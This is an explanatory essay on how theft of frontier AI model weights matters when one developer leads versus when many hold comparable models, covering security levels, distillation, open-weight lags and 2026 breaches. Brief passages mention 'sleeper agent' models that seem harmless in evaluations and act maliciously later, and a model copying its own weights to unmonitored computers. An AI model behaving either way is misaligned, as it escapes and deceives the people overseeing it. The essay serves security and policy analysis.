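# What the theft of an AI model would change when one project leads and when many hold comparable models

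## What is stolen, and what "concentrated" and "diffused" mean

Stealing an AI model means copying its weights without authorisation. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and together they make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run it. Researchers in AI security and policy disagree about how much a theft would change, and much of the disagreement is about how far that depends on what models others already have. Some fear theft most when one developer is far ahead and has an advantage to lose. Others think stolen weights matter little once many developers have comparable models. Still others worry about theft in that situation too, because each holder of a dangerous model is another target.

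### What a thief can take

Weights attract thieves because they hold the results of everything expensive that goes into a model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) lists the chips, data and methods needed to build a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its day), and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips all of that and, by RAND's account, needs only the model's architecture and chips to run it, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is the arrangement the weights fit into, and a thief might work it out from the file itself.

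The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs them on a system it controls, so it could find and ban accounts that used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody can ban a user who runs a copy on private machines. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, adds that a thief can strip out the safety training.

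Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, inspect, alter and run. The weights of a closed-weight model stay with the company, and customers usually reach the model through an online service, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) explains. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies after that. Open-weight models still affect how much harm a theft does, because any would-be thief with the chips to run it already has at least the best open-weight model.

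Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a developer uses to train its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares their value to a thief with that of weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model that can be run and adapted without further research. A stolen method gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. A rival who had obtained this technique before it was published could have made each of its later models far more usable.

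The gains from such methods accumulate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. But to use a stolen method, a thief needs its own chips, data and engineers. A criminal gang could do a good deal with stolen weights but could do very little with a training recipe except sell it.

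Methods are also far easier to smuggle out than weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, treats one kilobyte of text as a serious leak of a month's most important secrets, and compares it with two terabytes for a model's weights. (Dean puts the ratio at about a million, but these figures give about two billion.) An employee can memorize a kilobyte of text and walk out with it. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, since weights reveal some of the methods behind them.

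In distillation, a developer puts questions to another company's model without breaking in, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Chinese companies and universities do this widely with American models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing it on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation gives a developer less than a stolen copy would, because it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities and still requires advanced computing power.

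However, it can transfer skills without the safeguards. OpenAI made this point in November 2026, and OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) summarised it. OpenAI also tested how much seeing a model's hidden reasoning helps a copyist. It trained two versions of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The version that saw the exact reasoning usually did better at first than the version that saw summaries. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computing power tested.

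### Attackers and security levels

The likelihood of a theft depends on who attempts it and how well the developer guards the file. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level should stop. It labels the attacker classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity".

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
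| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders (OC3) | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money and more access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in standard operations (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

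None of the levels guarantees protection. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by state agencies, but the most capable states can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. RAND claims only that a system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority attacks. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, which would leave them open to a standard state operation. A company can also protect some assets better than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the scale to algorithmic secrets, describe a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

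A fair comparison between one project and several has to assume the same security level for all of them. If the lone project were at SL4 and each of five competitors at SL2, part of any difference in harm would come from unequal security rather than the number of projects.

### Three measures of concentration

A world is concentrated when one project's best model is far ahead of anyone else's, and diffused when many independent actors hold models close to the best one. Most real situations lie somewhere between, and three measures help show where.

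The simplest measure of concentration is the number of holders. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, uses it to distinguish two versions of a plan for companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). One version has a single lead company and the other has several, which Bostrom considers closer to the present situation. A count alone misses differences in model quality, since one of five developers may have a good model and the other four poor ones.

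The lead over the next holder fills that gap. It is the number of months of the leader's progress between its best model and a rival's. The unit matters because AI models increasingly help with AI research. If the leader's models double its pace, a rival six months behind on the calendar is behind by a year of progress at the old speed. In Dean's scenario, the leading American company is about six months ahead of China on the calendar, and he expects that lead to matter more as the research advantage compounds.

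Shares of computing power show how much each holder can do with its model. Suppose five companies have equally good models and one owns 80 percent of the chips. That company can run many more copies than the other four together. This world is diffused when measured by the number of holders or the size of the lead, but close to concentrated when measured by computing power. The measures can also move together. In Bostrom's single-company version, governments might restrict competitors' access to chips and let the leader buy rivals, which would reduce the number of holders, lengthen the lead and gather the computing power in one place.

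None of the three has a single value for the whole world, because each depends on who the thief is. Suppose five American companies have equal models. If one steals another's weights, it gets roughly what it already had, though it may still learn something from the other's methods, since equal models can be built in different ways. A state whose best model is eighteen months behind would gain eighteen months by stealing from any of the five. The same world is therefore diffused for the companies but concentrated for the state, which also has five possible targets.

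A criminal group with no laboratory starts with the best open-weight model it has the chips to run, plus whatever paid services allow it to do. Two thieves can therefore gain very different amounts from stealing the same file.

### The difference a theft makes

The consequence of a theft is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. The value of the stolen file is a poor guide to that difference, because the thief might soon have obtained something as good another way.

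A simple sum makes the idea more exact. Let *W* be the number of months the thief would otherwise have waited for an equally good model from any source: its own research, an open-weight release, distillation or a purchase. Let *A* be the absorption time, the months the thief needs to get the stolen weights running usefully at scale. The theft then brings the capability forward by

*W* − *A* months,

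or by nothing if *A* is as large as *W*. A thief with a wait of twelve months and an absorption time of two gains ten months. If a comparable open-weight model were due in four months, the same theft would gain only two. And *W* equals the leader's lead only when the thief advances at the leader's pace with no outside help; a slower thief waits longer.

The sum leaves out what happens after the theft. The victim goes on improving its models while the thief works with the version it stole. The thief may also use the stolen model to speed up its own research, in which case it still benefits after that model is out of date.

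A theft that gains the thief ten months can do harm in two ways. Lead loss is the harm from narrowing the victim's advantage over a rival, as when a state uses a stolen model in its own AI laboratory. Misuse loss is the harm from giving a dangerous capability to someone who will use it, whoever is ahead. A gang that uses the model to break into hospitals causes this kind of loss, though it may not affect the race between developers. One theft can cause both, for example if a state uses the model to catch up and then to attack another country's power grid.

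Lead loss is much more disputable as a harm than the example of the gang in the hospital, because it depends on whose lead it is and what the leader would have done with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly write that when a broad improvement in AI methods spreads, the developer that made it usually loses money, but whether society loses is "highly contested".

The two losses also respond differently to the number of holders. Lead loss shrinks as the lead shrinks, and it almost disappears between equals. Misuse loss depends on whether the person who would do harm could already get the capability. According to researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so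 the hackers didn't need to steal one, and a stolen model of equal skill would have added little. Anthropic, by contrast, has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and lets selected organisations use it for defensive work. An outsider who wants that level of skill for an attack might have to steal it, even if four more companies held equally good models and restricted them as tightly.

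The main positions differ on which loss dominates. Anyone who thinks it is lead loss will worry most about theft from a lone leader, and less when many projects hold comparable models. Someone who thinks it is misuse loss will not be reassured by extra holders unless the capability is already public, since each holder adds another place from which it can escape.

### The situation in late 2026

Advanced AI is fairly diffused in late 2026, measured by the number of holders. The American warning about distillation named four US model families as targets: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Z.AI have recently released advanced models.

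The lead is harder to judge. Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Those are the company's own results, and OpenAI presented newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Computing power is probably less evenly spread than good models, at least between the United States and China. American rules limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and the US government said on 16 November that it would tighten them.

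The supply of open weights may also be shrinking. Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without its weights, and a draft Chinese export rule could restrict foreign use of models that officials deem "world-leading". If other developers also withhold their weights, outsiders who now rely on free models will wait longer for the next one, and theft will be worth more to them.

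Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be contained. Its sources for the count concern a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks gave everyone access at about the same time, unlike a rival's secret copying.

News reports since October 2026 describe several breaches at AI companies, but no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights. The closest case is Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs models for other businesses. Intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customers' accounts and sometimes reached datasets and unfinished models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). A second attack, on 24 October, came through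 an outside cloud provider and exposed tens of thousands of files.

Other incidents that autumn threatened secrets more than weights. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. People familiar with the company also told NDTV that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights or source code, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report. The same summary describes a breach of Anthropic's internal messaging system that took less than 12 hours. A former OpenAI researcher says in it that staff conversations can reveal how a company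 trains its models even when the weights stay safe.

This short public record is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND notes that most such intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A state that had copied a leading model would also have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

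## The case that theft from a lone leader overturns the balance of power

Those most worried about a lone leader's weights think a single theft could erase a lead that took years of work and spending to build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in June 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote about the United States and China rather than one company, but he expected a few American laboratories to be far ahead of everyone else, so China would have about as much to gain from a theft as if a single project led.

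By autumn 2026 members of Congress from both parties were making similar arguments. On 30 September Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alexandra Alper described the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights. He added that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. He treated theft by a hostile non-state group as a separate danger that could threaten humanity as a whole.

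### From one file to a lost lead

The argument starts from the difference in cost between building a model and stealing one. A country may spend trillions of dollars on chips, power and researchers, but the result is, as Aschenbrenner puts it, "just a large file of numbers on a server". Even the most ambitious state operation in RAND's classification, at up to $1 billion, could copy that file for a tiny fraction of what the victim had spent.

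Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley made a milder comparison in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, writing that taking weights is less like stealing a blueprint and more like "stealing a finished AI product" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

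A stolen model goes out of date, and the leader will soon have a better one. Aschenbrenner accepts this for older models, and says that GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would have done little for China. He fears the theft of a model that can do an AI researcher's job, just as such models begin to rapidly build better successors, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. China could set the stolen model to work on its own research "even if they had previously been way behind", and then, he writes, "Any lead the US had would vanish."

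A model that does research matters much more because it can widen the leader's advantage. An ordinary month of progress is what researchers achieve in a month without AI help. Suppose the leader is 12 ordinary months ahead and its new model triples its research pace, while the rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made another 36 ordinary months of progress and the rival 12, so the gap has grown from 12 ordinary months to 36.

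Now suppose the rival steals the model on the first day and takes two months to get it running. In that time the leader, working at triple pace, moves ahead of the stolen version by what would ordinarily be six months of progress. From then on both work at triple pace, so the gap stays the same. The leader is then two calendar months ahead, instead of the year it would have been ahead without the theft.

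By the calculation in the previous section (the wait minus the absorption time), this theft brings the capability forward by only 10 months. Its effect on the gap after a year is three times as large, because the rival keeps using the stolen model for research. But the example favors the thief by assuming that the rival has as many chips and as good a staff as the leader, and that the leader's later models don't speed up its research any further. A thief short of computing power would gain much less.

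If this reasoning is right, the best target may be a model that the public has never seen. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes this point about "internal models", which companies are still testing or keep for their own research. It argues that stealing them could speed up Chinese AI research enough to bring lasting parity with the United States. Chinese developers could also distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer advanced chips, which would help them get round some American export controls. Outsiders cannot see internal models, so they would struggle to tell how large a lead the theft had removed.

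In 2024, Aschenbrenner worried even more about the theft of algorithmic secrets. He estimated that American methods could become as valuable to China as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he thought export controls raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is a secret that was kept. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi withheld his measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. Soon afterwards the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner calls this the wrong turn that doomed the German bomb effort. The example supports his view that one piece of knowledge can matter a great deal, but because it concerns a method, it offers little evidence about what a rival could have done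 with a finished device.

### Why a short lead might be decisive

The argument also requires that a small lead in AI can decide a war or a contest in cyberspace. If a year's lead gave little advantage, closing a one-year gap would not upset the balance of power. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months' lead in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could bring a decisive military advantage.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, lists capability thresholds that "flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI most likely to affect international security. The paper does not discuss stolen weights, but these thresholds suggest when a theft might overturn the balance of power. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail or by threatening to retaliate.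 A capability would flip it if one side could suddenly defeat the defences or the retaliation that had kept the other side safe.

Pruet and colleagues' main example is the submarine. Three NATO countries and Russia keep nuclear missiles on submarines because they are hard to find, so an enemy cannot count on destroying them in a surprise attack. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

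They also describe a threshold in planning, where a modest improvement in the model may open up a whole set of new tactics. Military plans can contain traps, in which a first move looks attractive and turns out badly only several decisions later. If one side's AI can reliably look ten decisions ahead and the other's only five, the first side can set traps that the second cannot see. A rival that stole the better model could see the same traps.

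How much a theft matters depends on whether the benefits of AI grow gradually or suddenly. Pruet and colleagues distinguish between AI that improves gradually as developers spend more on it and AI whose abilities jump. Suppose a rival's model is 90 percent as good as the leader's. If the benefits grow gradually, the rival already has most of them and would gain only the rest from a theft. But if the leader has crossed a threshold that the rival is just below, the rival has almost none of the benefits, and a theft would give it all of them.

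The effect of a theft also depends on when it happens. If a thief copies the model just before the leader crosses the threshold, the stolen model still lacks the decisive capability, and the leader may develop it first.

One theft might carry a rival over several thresholds at once. Pruet and colleagues note that leading models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at about the same time. If that continues, the first developer to cross one threshold will be the first to cross many. They also consider "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity.

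In cybersecurity, politicians can point to a current model, Anthropic's Mythos. Republican congressman Bill Huizenga cited it when he argued for stopping China from stealing American advances, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. His bill concerned distillation, but the worry applies more strongly to stolen weights. A leader whose model finds software flaws first can repair its own systems and attack other people's, but a thief with the same model could look for the same flaws.

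No one yet knows whether thresholds like these exist. Pruet and colleagues present them as open questions and do not predict whether or when AI will reach them. They also say that researchers have rarely measured AI's effect on the pace of science. The step from a small lead to a decisive one is therefore the least certain part of the argument, and much of the rest depends on it.

### Dependence on a single model

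A lone leader's model could also become the one everybody uses. If banks, hospitals, power companies and armed forces all build their software on it, they share its weaknesses. Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop, where one disease can kill everything. An input that makes one copy of a system fail can make every copy fail, which is less likely when the systems differ.

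Stolen weights would help an attacker find such an input. Someone who probes a model through an online service sees only its answers, but an attacker with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the model's output. The attacker can use this to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, making millions of attempts without being observed. An attack that works on the stolen copy may work on every system that uses the same model, except where a system's operators have added their own protections.

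Publishing the weights would give attackers the same opportunity, but it would also help defenders. CBS News reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that open models let people discover and repair vulnerabilities. After a secret theft, the thief can search the model for flaws but outside defenders cannot. The developer still can, but it may not know that anyone else is looking.

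An episode in June 2026 involved no theft but showed how suddenly a problem with one supplier can affect all its customers. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) recounts that the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions after eighteen days. Customers could use other companies' models in the meantime, but if one project had been far ahead, those alternatives would have been much worse.

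The danger from a shared weakness is limited because the developer can repair a flaw it finds, and an attack on one version may fail on the next. Having several suppliers doesn't remove the danger, since an attack designed for one model sometimes works on others. Although the thief and the victim both have the model, only the victim's economy runs on it, and this dependence creates an inequality that copying alone does not.

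### Parity or reversal

A stolen model, unlike a stolen warship, also stays with its owner. The theft itself only adds a second holder, so "overturns" is too strong a word for its effect. Aschenbrenner and Khanna both describe a lead that disappears, and neither says that the thief would take the lead just by copying the file. In the worked example above, the victim stays two months ahead. The Soviet atomic bomb, which drew on stolen American designs, ended the American monopoly but left the American arsenal intact.

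A thief could come out ahead if it also had more computing power, which would let it test more research ideas with the same model. Aschenbrenner forecast that China might outbuild the United States and would find it much easier to construct a 100-gigawatt computing cluster. In late 2026 the United States probably still has the advantage in chips, so for now a contest between equal models would favour the victim.

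The thief might also be less cautious. Aschenbrenner expects that China would skip safety precautions that a responsible American project would take. If the victim tests each new model for three months before using it in research and the thief tests for two weeks, a two-month gap could soon close. Government orders would slow only the victim. If someone had stolen Mythos 5 before June 2026, the stolen copy could have kept running through the eighteen days of restrictions.

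However, safety tests help a developer find out whether it can control its model. A thief who skips them to save time might overtake the victim and then lose control of the AI it used to do so. The victim might also drop its own precautions to stay ahead. That would remove the thief's advantage in speed, but both sides would then be taking the same risks.

The remaining way for a thief to reverse the balance is to damage the victim. The Cipher Brief lists sabotage as a separate danger from theft and cites an experiment in which researchers made "sleeper agent" models, which appeared harmless in evaluations and behaved maliciously later. An intruder who could copy the weights might sometimes also be able to alter them or corrupt the next model's training. The thief would then have a sound copy while the victim trusted a faulty one. An attack on a weakness shared by all the victim's systems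 could do even more harm. But each of these attacks would be a second operation that could fail, and the victim may have a clean copy to restore.

### What the end of a monopoly would change

People who fear theft from a lone leader can argue that even if theft only brings a rival level, that is bad enough, because it takes away the leader's most valuable advantage, which is time. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would give it none. He suggests the margin could be used for an extra six months of research on keeping AI under control, for work on defences after someone invents a new weapon of mass destruction, or to give officials time to make good decisions. A leader whose rival is two months behind cannot pause for six months without being overtaken.

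A trading firm can lose its advantage in a similar way. People in the business told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough information to reduce their firm's advantage to about zero. The firm would still have its method, but it would lose the profit that came from being the only one to use it.

Thresholds strengthen this reply because a theft may not restore the earlier balance. Suppose the leader alone learns to find submarines, so its rival's missiles are no longer safe at sea. If the rival then steals the model and learns to do the same, it can threaten the leader in return. But now neither side can hide its submarines, and each may fear that the other will strike first. Both countries could be in more danger than if neither had the capability.

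The reply is persuasive about the value of a long lead, but it only holds if the leader would use the time well. If the leader would have raced ahead without pausing, the theft would not reduce the amount of safety work done. Anyone who fears what a single company or government would do with unmatched power may even prefer that a second one has the same model. Aschenbrenner's case depends on trusting the United States with the lead more than China, a judgement that many people outside both countries might not share.

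The argument also assumes that the leader has a long lead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. A year later The Cipher Brief cited expert estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind, and by late 2026 several Chinese companies had released advanced models. Long leads may be hard to build in AI, or the secrets may have leaked, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Either way, theft cannot erase a two-year lead if the leading country is only seven months ahead.

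## The case that one theft matters little when many hold comparable models

A stolen AI model helps a thief only as far as it can do more than the best model the thief could already use. When many developers hold comparable models, a thief can often download one, pay to use one or build one, so a stolen copy adds little.

The size of the margin depends on what the thief wants to do. Last year's free model may be good enough for a gang that writes fraudulent emails but fall far short of what a state laboratory needs to build the next frontier model.

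### What a thief would gain

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee reviews the reasons someone might steal a frontier model and finds several weak. He describes the blog post as hastily written, and it offers reasoning but no data.

Selling public access to a stolen model would probably not pay. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI's prices. A thief might do better with an unreleased model, but Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing its own copy and winning on price. He admits that corporate bureaucracy might slow this response.

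The thief could instead sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much. If open-weight models are "just a couple months behind the frontier", the buyer's advantage would last only that long, and the buyer would have as much trouble as the thief making money from the model. This seems right for a commercial buyer, but a government at war might pay a lot for a two-month advantage.

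A thief also learns little from stolen weights about how to train the next model. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture and not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about the company's methods. A commenter on the post doubts that current models contain such information. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. If so, the secrets may be more valuable than the weights when many hold comparable models, because free models can't replace the secrets.

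A thief might also have motives other than money or research, such as wanting a model to use for mass surveillance or weapons development without safeguards. People can already use open-weight models this way, so the theft matters only if the stolen model is more capable. The next section covers cases where it is.

An activist might publish a stolen model because they believe in open software. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do this, because the victim could identify its model and the diplomatic consequences would be serious. For example, a developer could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious copy.

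His list also includes theft by the model itself, which might copy its own weights to computers that its developer does not monitor. The argument from substitutes does not apply here, because the danger would come from the loss of supervision, not from any increase in the model's capability.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Banerjee's argument about price depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which others have measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the general ability of the two groups, and its *Open-weight models* lists newer results on particular skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A smaller analysis by yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses an index of general ability from the company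 Artificial Analysis.

| Measured by | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
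| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI combined results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that open-weight model, and counted the days from that date to the day in question.

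The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This test is generous, and the lag grows from four months to six if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright.

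AISI used two kinds of hacking test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The other test was a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025, so the lag of open models seems to have shortened since.

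In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. The two organisations used different tests, so this does not show that the lag had grown since July. Together, the measurements put the best free models between three and seven months behind the best public ones, so Banerjee's "couple months" is a little low.

Criminals can already do a good deal of harm with free models, without stealing one. Epoch AI reported in the same month that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between when a security fix for the Firefox browser is published and when it reaches users' computers. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

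Open-weight models can be cheaper to run, too. AISI calculated from the developers' advertised prices that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro is weaker, but an attacker could buy about 70 runs with it for the price of one with Claude. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it usually complied when AISI asked again.

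### The same reasoning in export law

In January 2025 the US government wrote the argument from substitutes into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, controlled exports of chips and of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It exempted open-weight models.

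The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Anyone could download the stronger model, so the bureau reasoned that people with hostile aims would have "no incentive to divert" the weaker ones. It gave a similar reason for not controlling models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Copies of these were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models.

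The exemption compared models by the amount of computation used to train them. An exporter had to estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations needed no licence. For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Each stronger open release would have raised the threshold and exempted more closed models.

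At the time, the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption probably made little immediate difference. It was meant for later years, when the best open-weight models would be much larger.

The bureau took a very different view of models above the line. It called the risks from even one diversion of an advanced model "extreme", because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's abilities permanently. The rule required a licence for a closed model whether it was slightly better than the best open one or years ahead of it. The bureau therefore accepted that a stolen model is worthless to a thief if it is no better than the best open one, but not that a small lead makes a theft unimportant.

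On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In the announcement, the department objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries, but did not dispute the reasoning about weaker models. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

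### Distillation as a cheaper route

If the free models are too weak, a thief may still find it easier to distill a better model than to steal it. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it requires only an account with the company that runs the better model.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued their joint warning about six Chinese companies in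 September.

These claims come from the accusers. Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, but it objects that the three companies used false accounts, broke its terms of service and evaded its ban on access from certain regions.

If the accusations are true, distillation gives developers less reason to steal weights whether one project leads or many hold comparable models, since even a lone leader exposes its best model to copying if it sells access. But a lone leader can cut off a developer it suspects of copying, and that developer then has no comparable model to turn to. When there are several sellers, a developer that loses access to Claude can try GPT or Gemini.

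The Diffusion Rule had already covered part of this. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished material from a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train the closed model to its own total. A small model distilled from a very large one could therefore need a licence. The bureau evidently thought that distillation could pass on much of what the larger model had gained from its training.

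Distillation may work least well for the skills that worry governments most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Moonshot's new model performed significantly below the latest frontier models in early hacking tests. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall. Distillation may miss these skills because a copyist can learn only from the answers it receives, and companies try to block requests for help with serious attacks. Someone who stole the weights would get all the model's skills, including hacking.

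### When a few months hide a large gap

A four-month lag can mean a large gap in capability. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best closed model was on average 8 points ahead of the best open one, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag looks shorter in months partly because the test for catching up is generous.

Progress on a single skill can be faster still. In Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, the best AI score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, while open models trailed by about seven months. If scores had risen steadily, that lag would equal a gap of about 36 percentage points.

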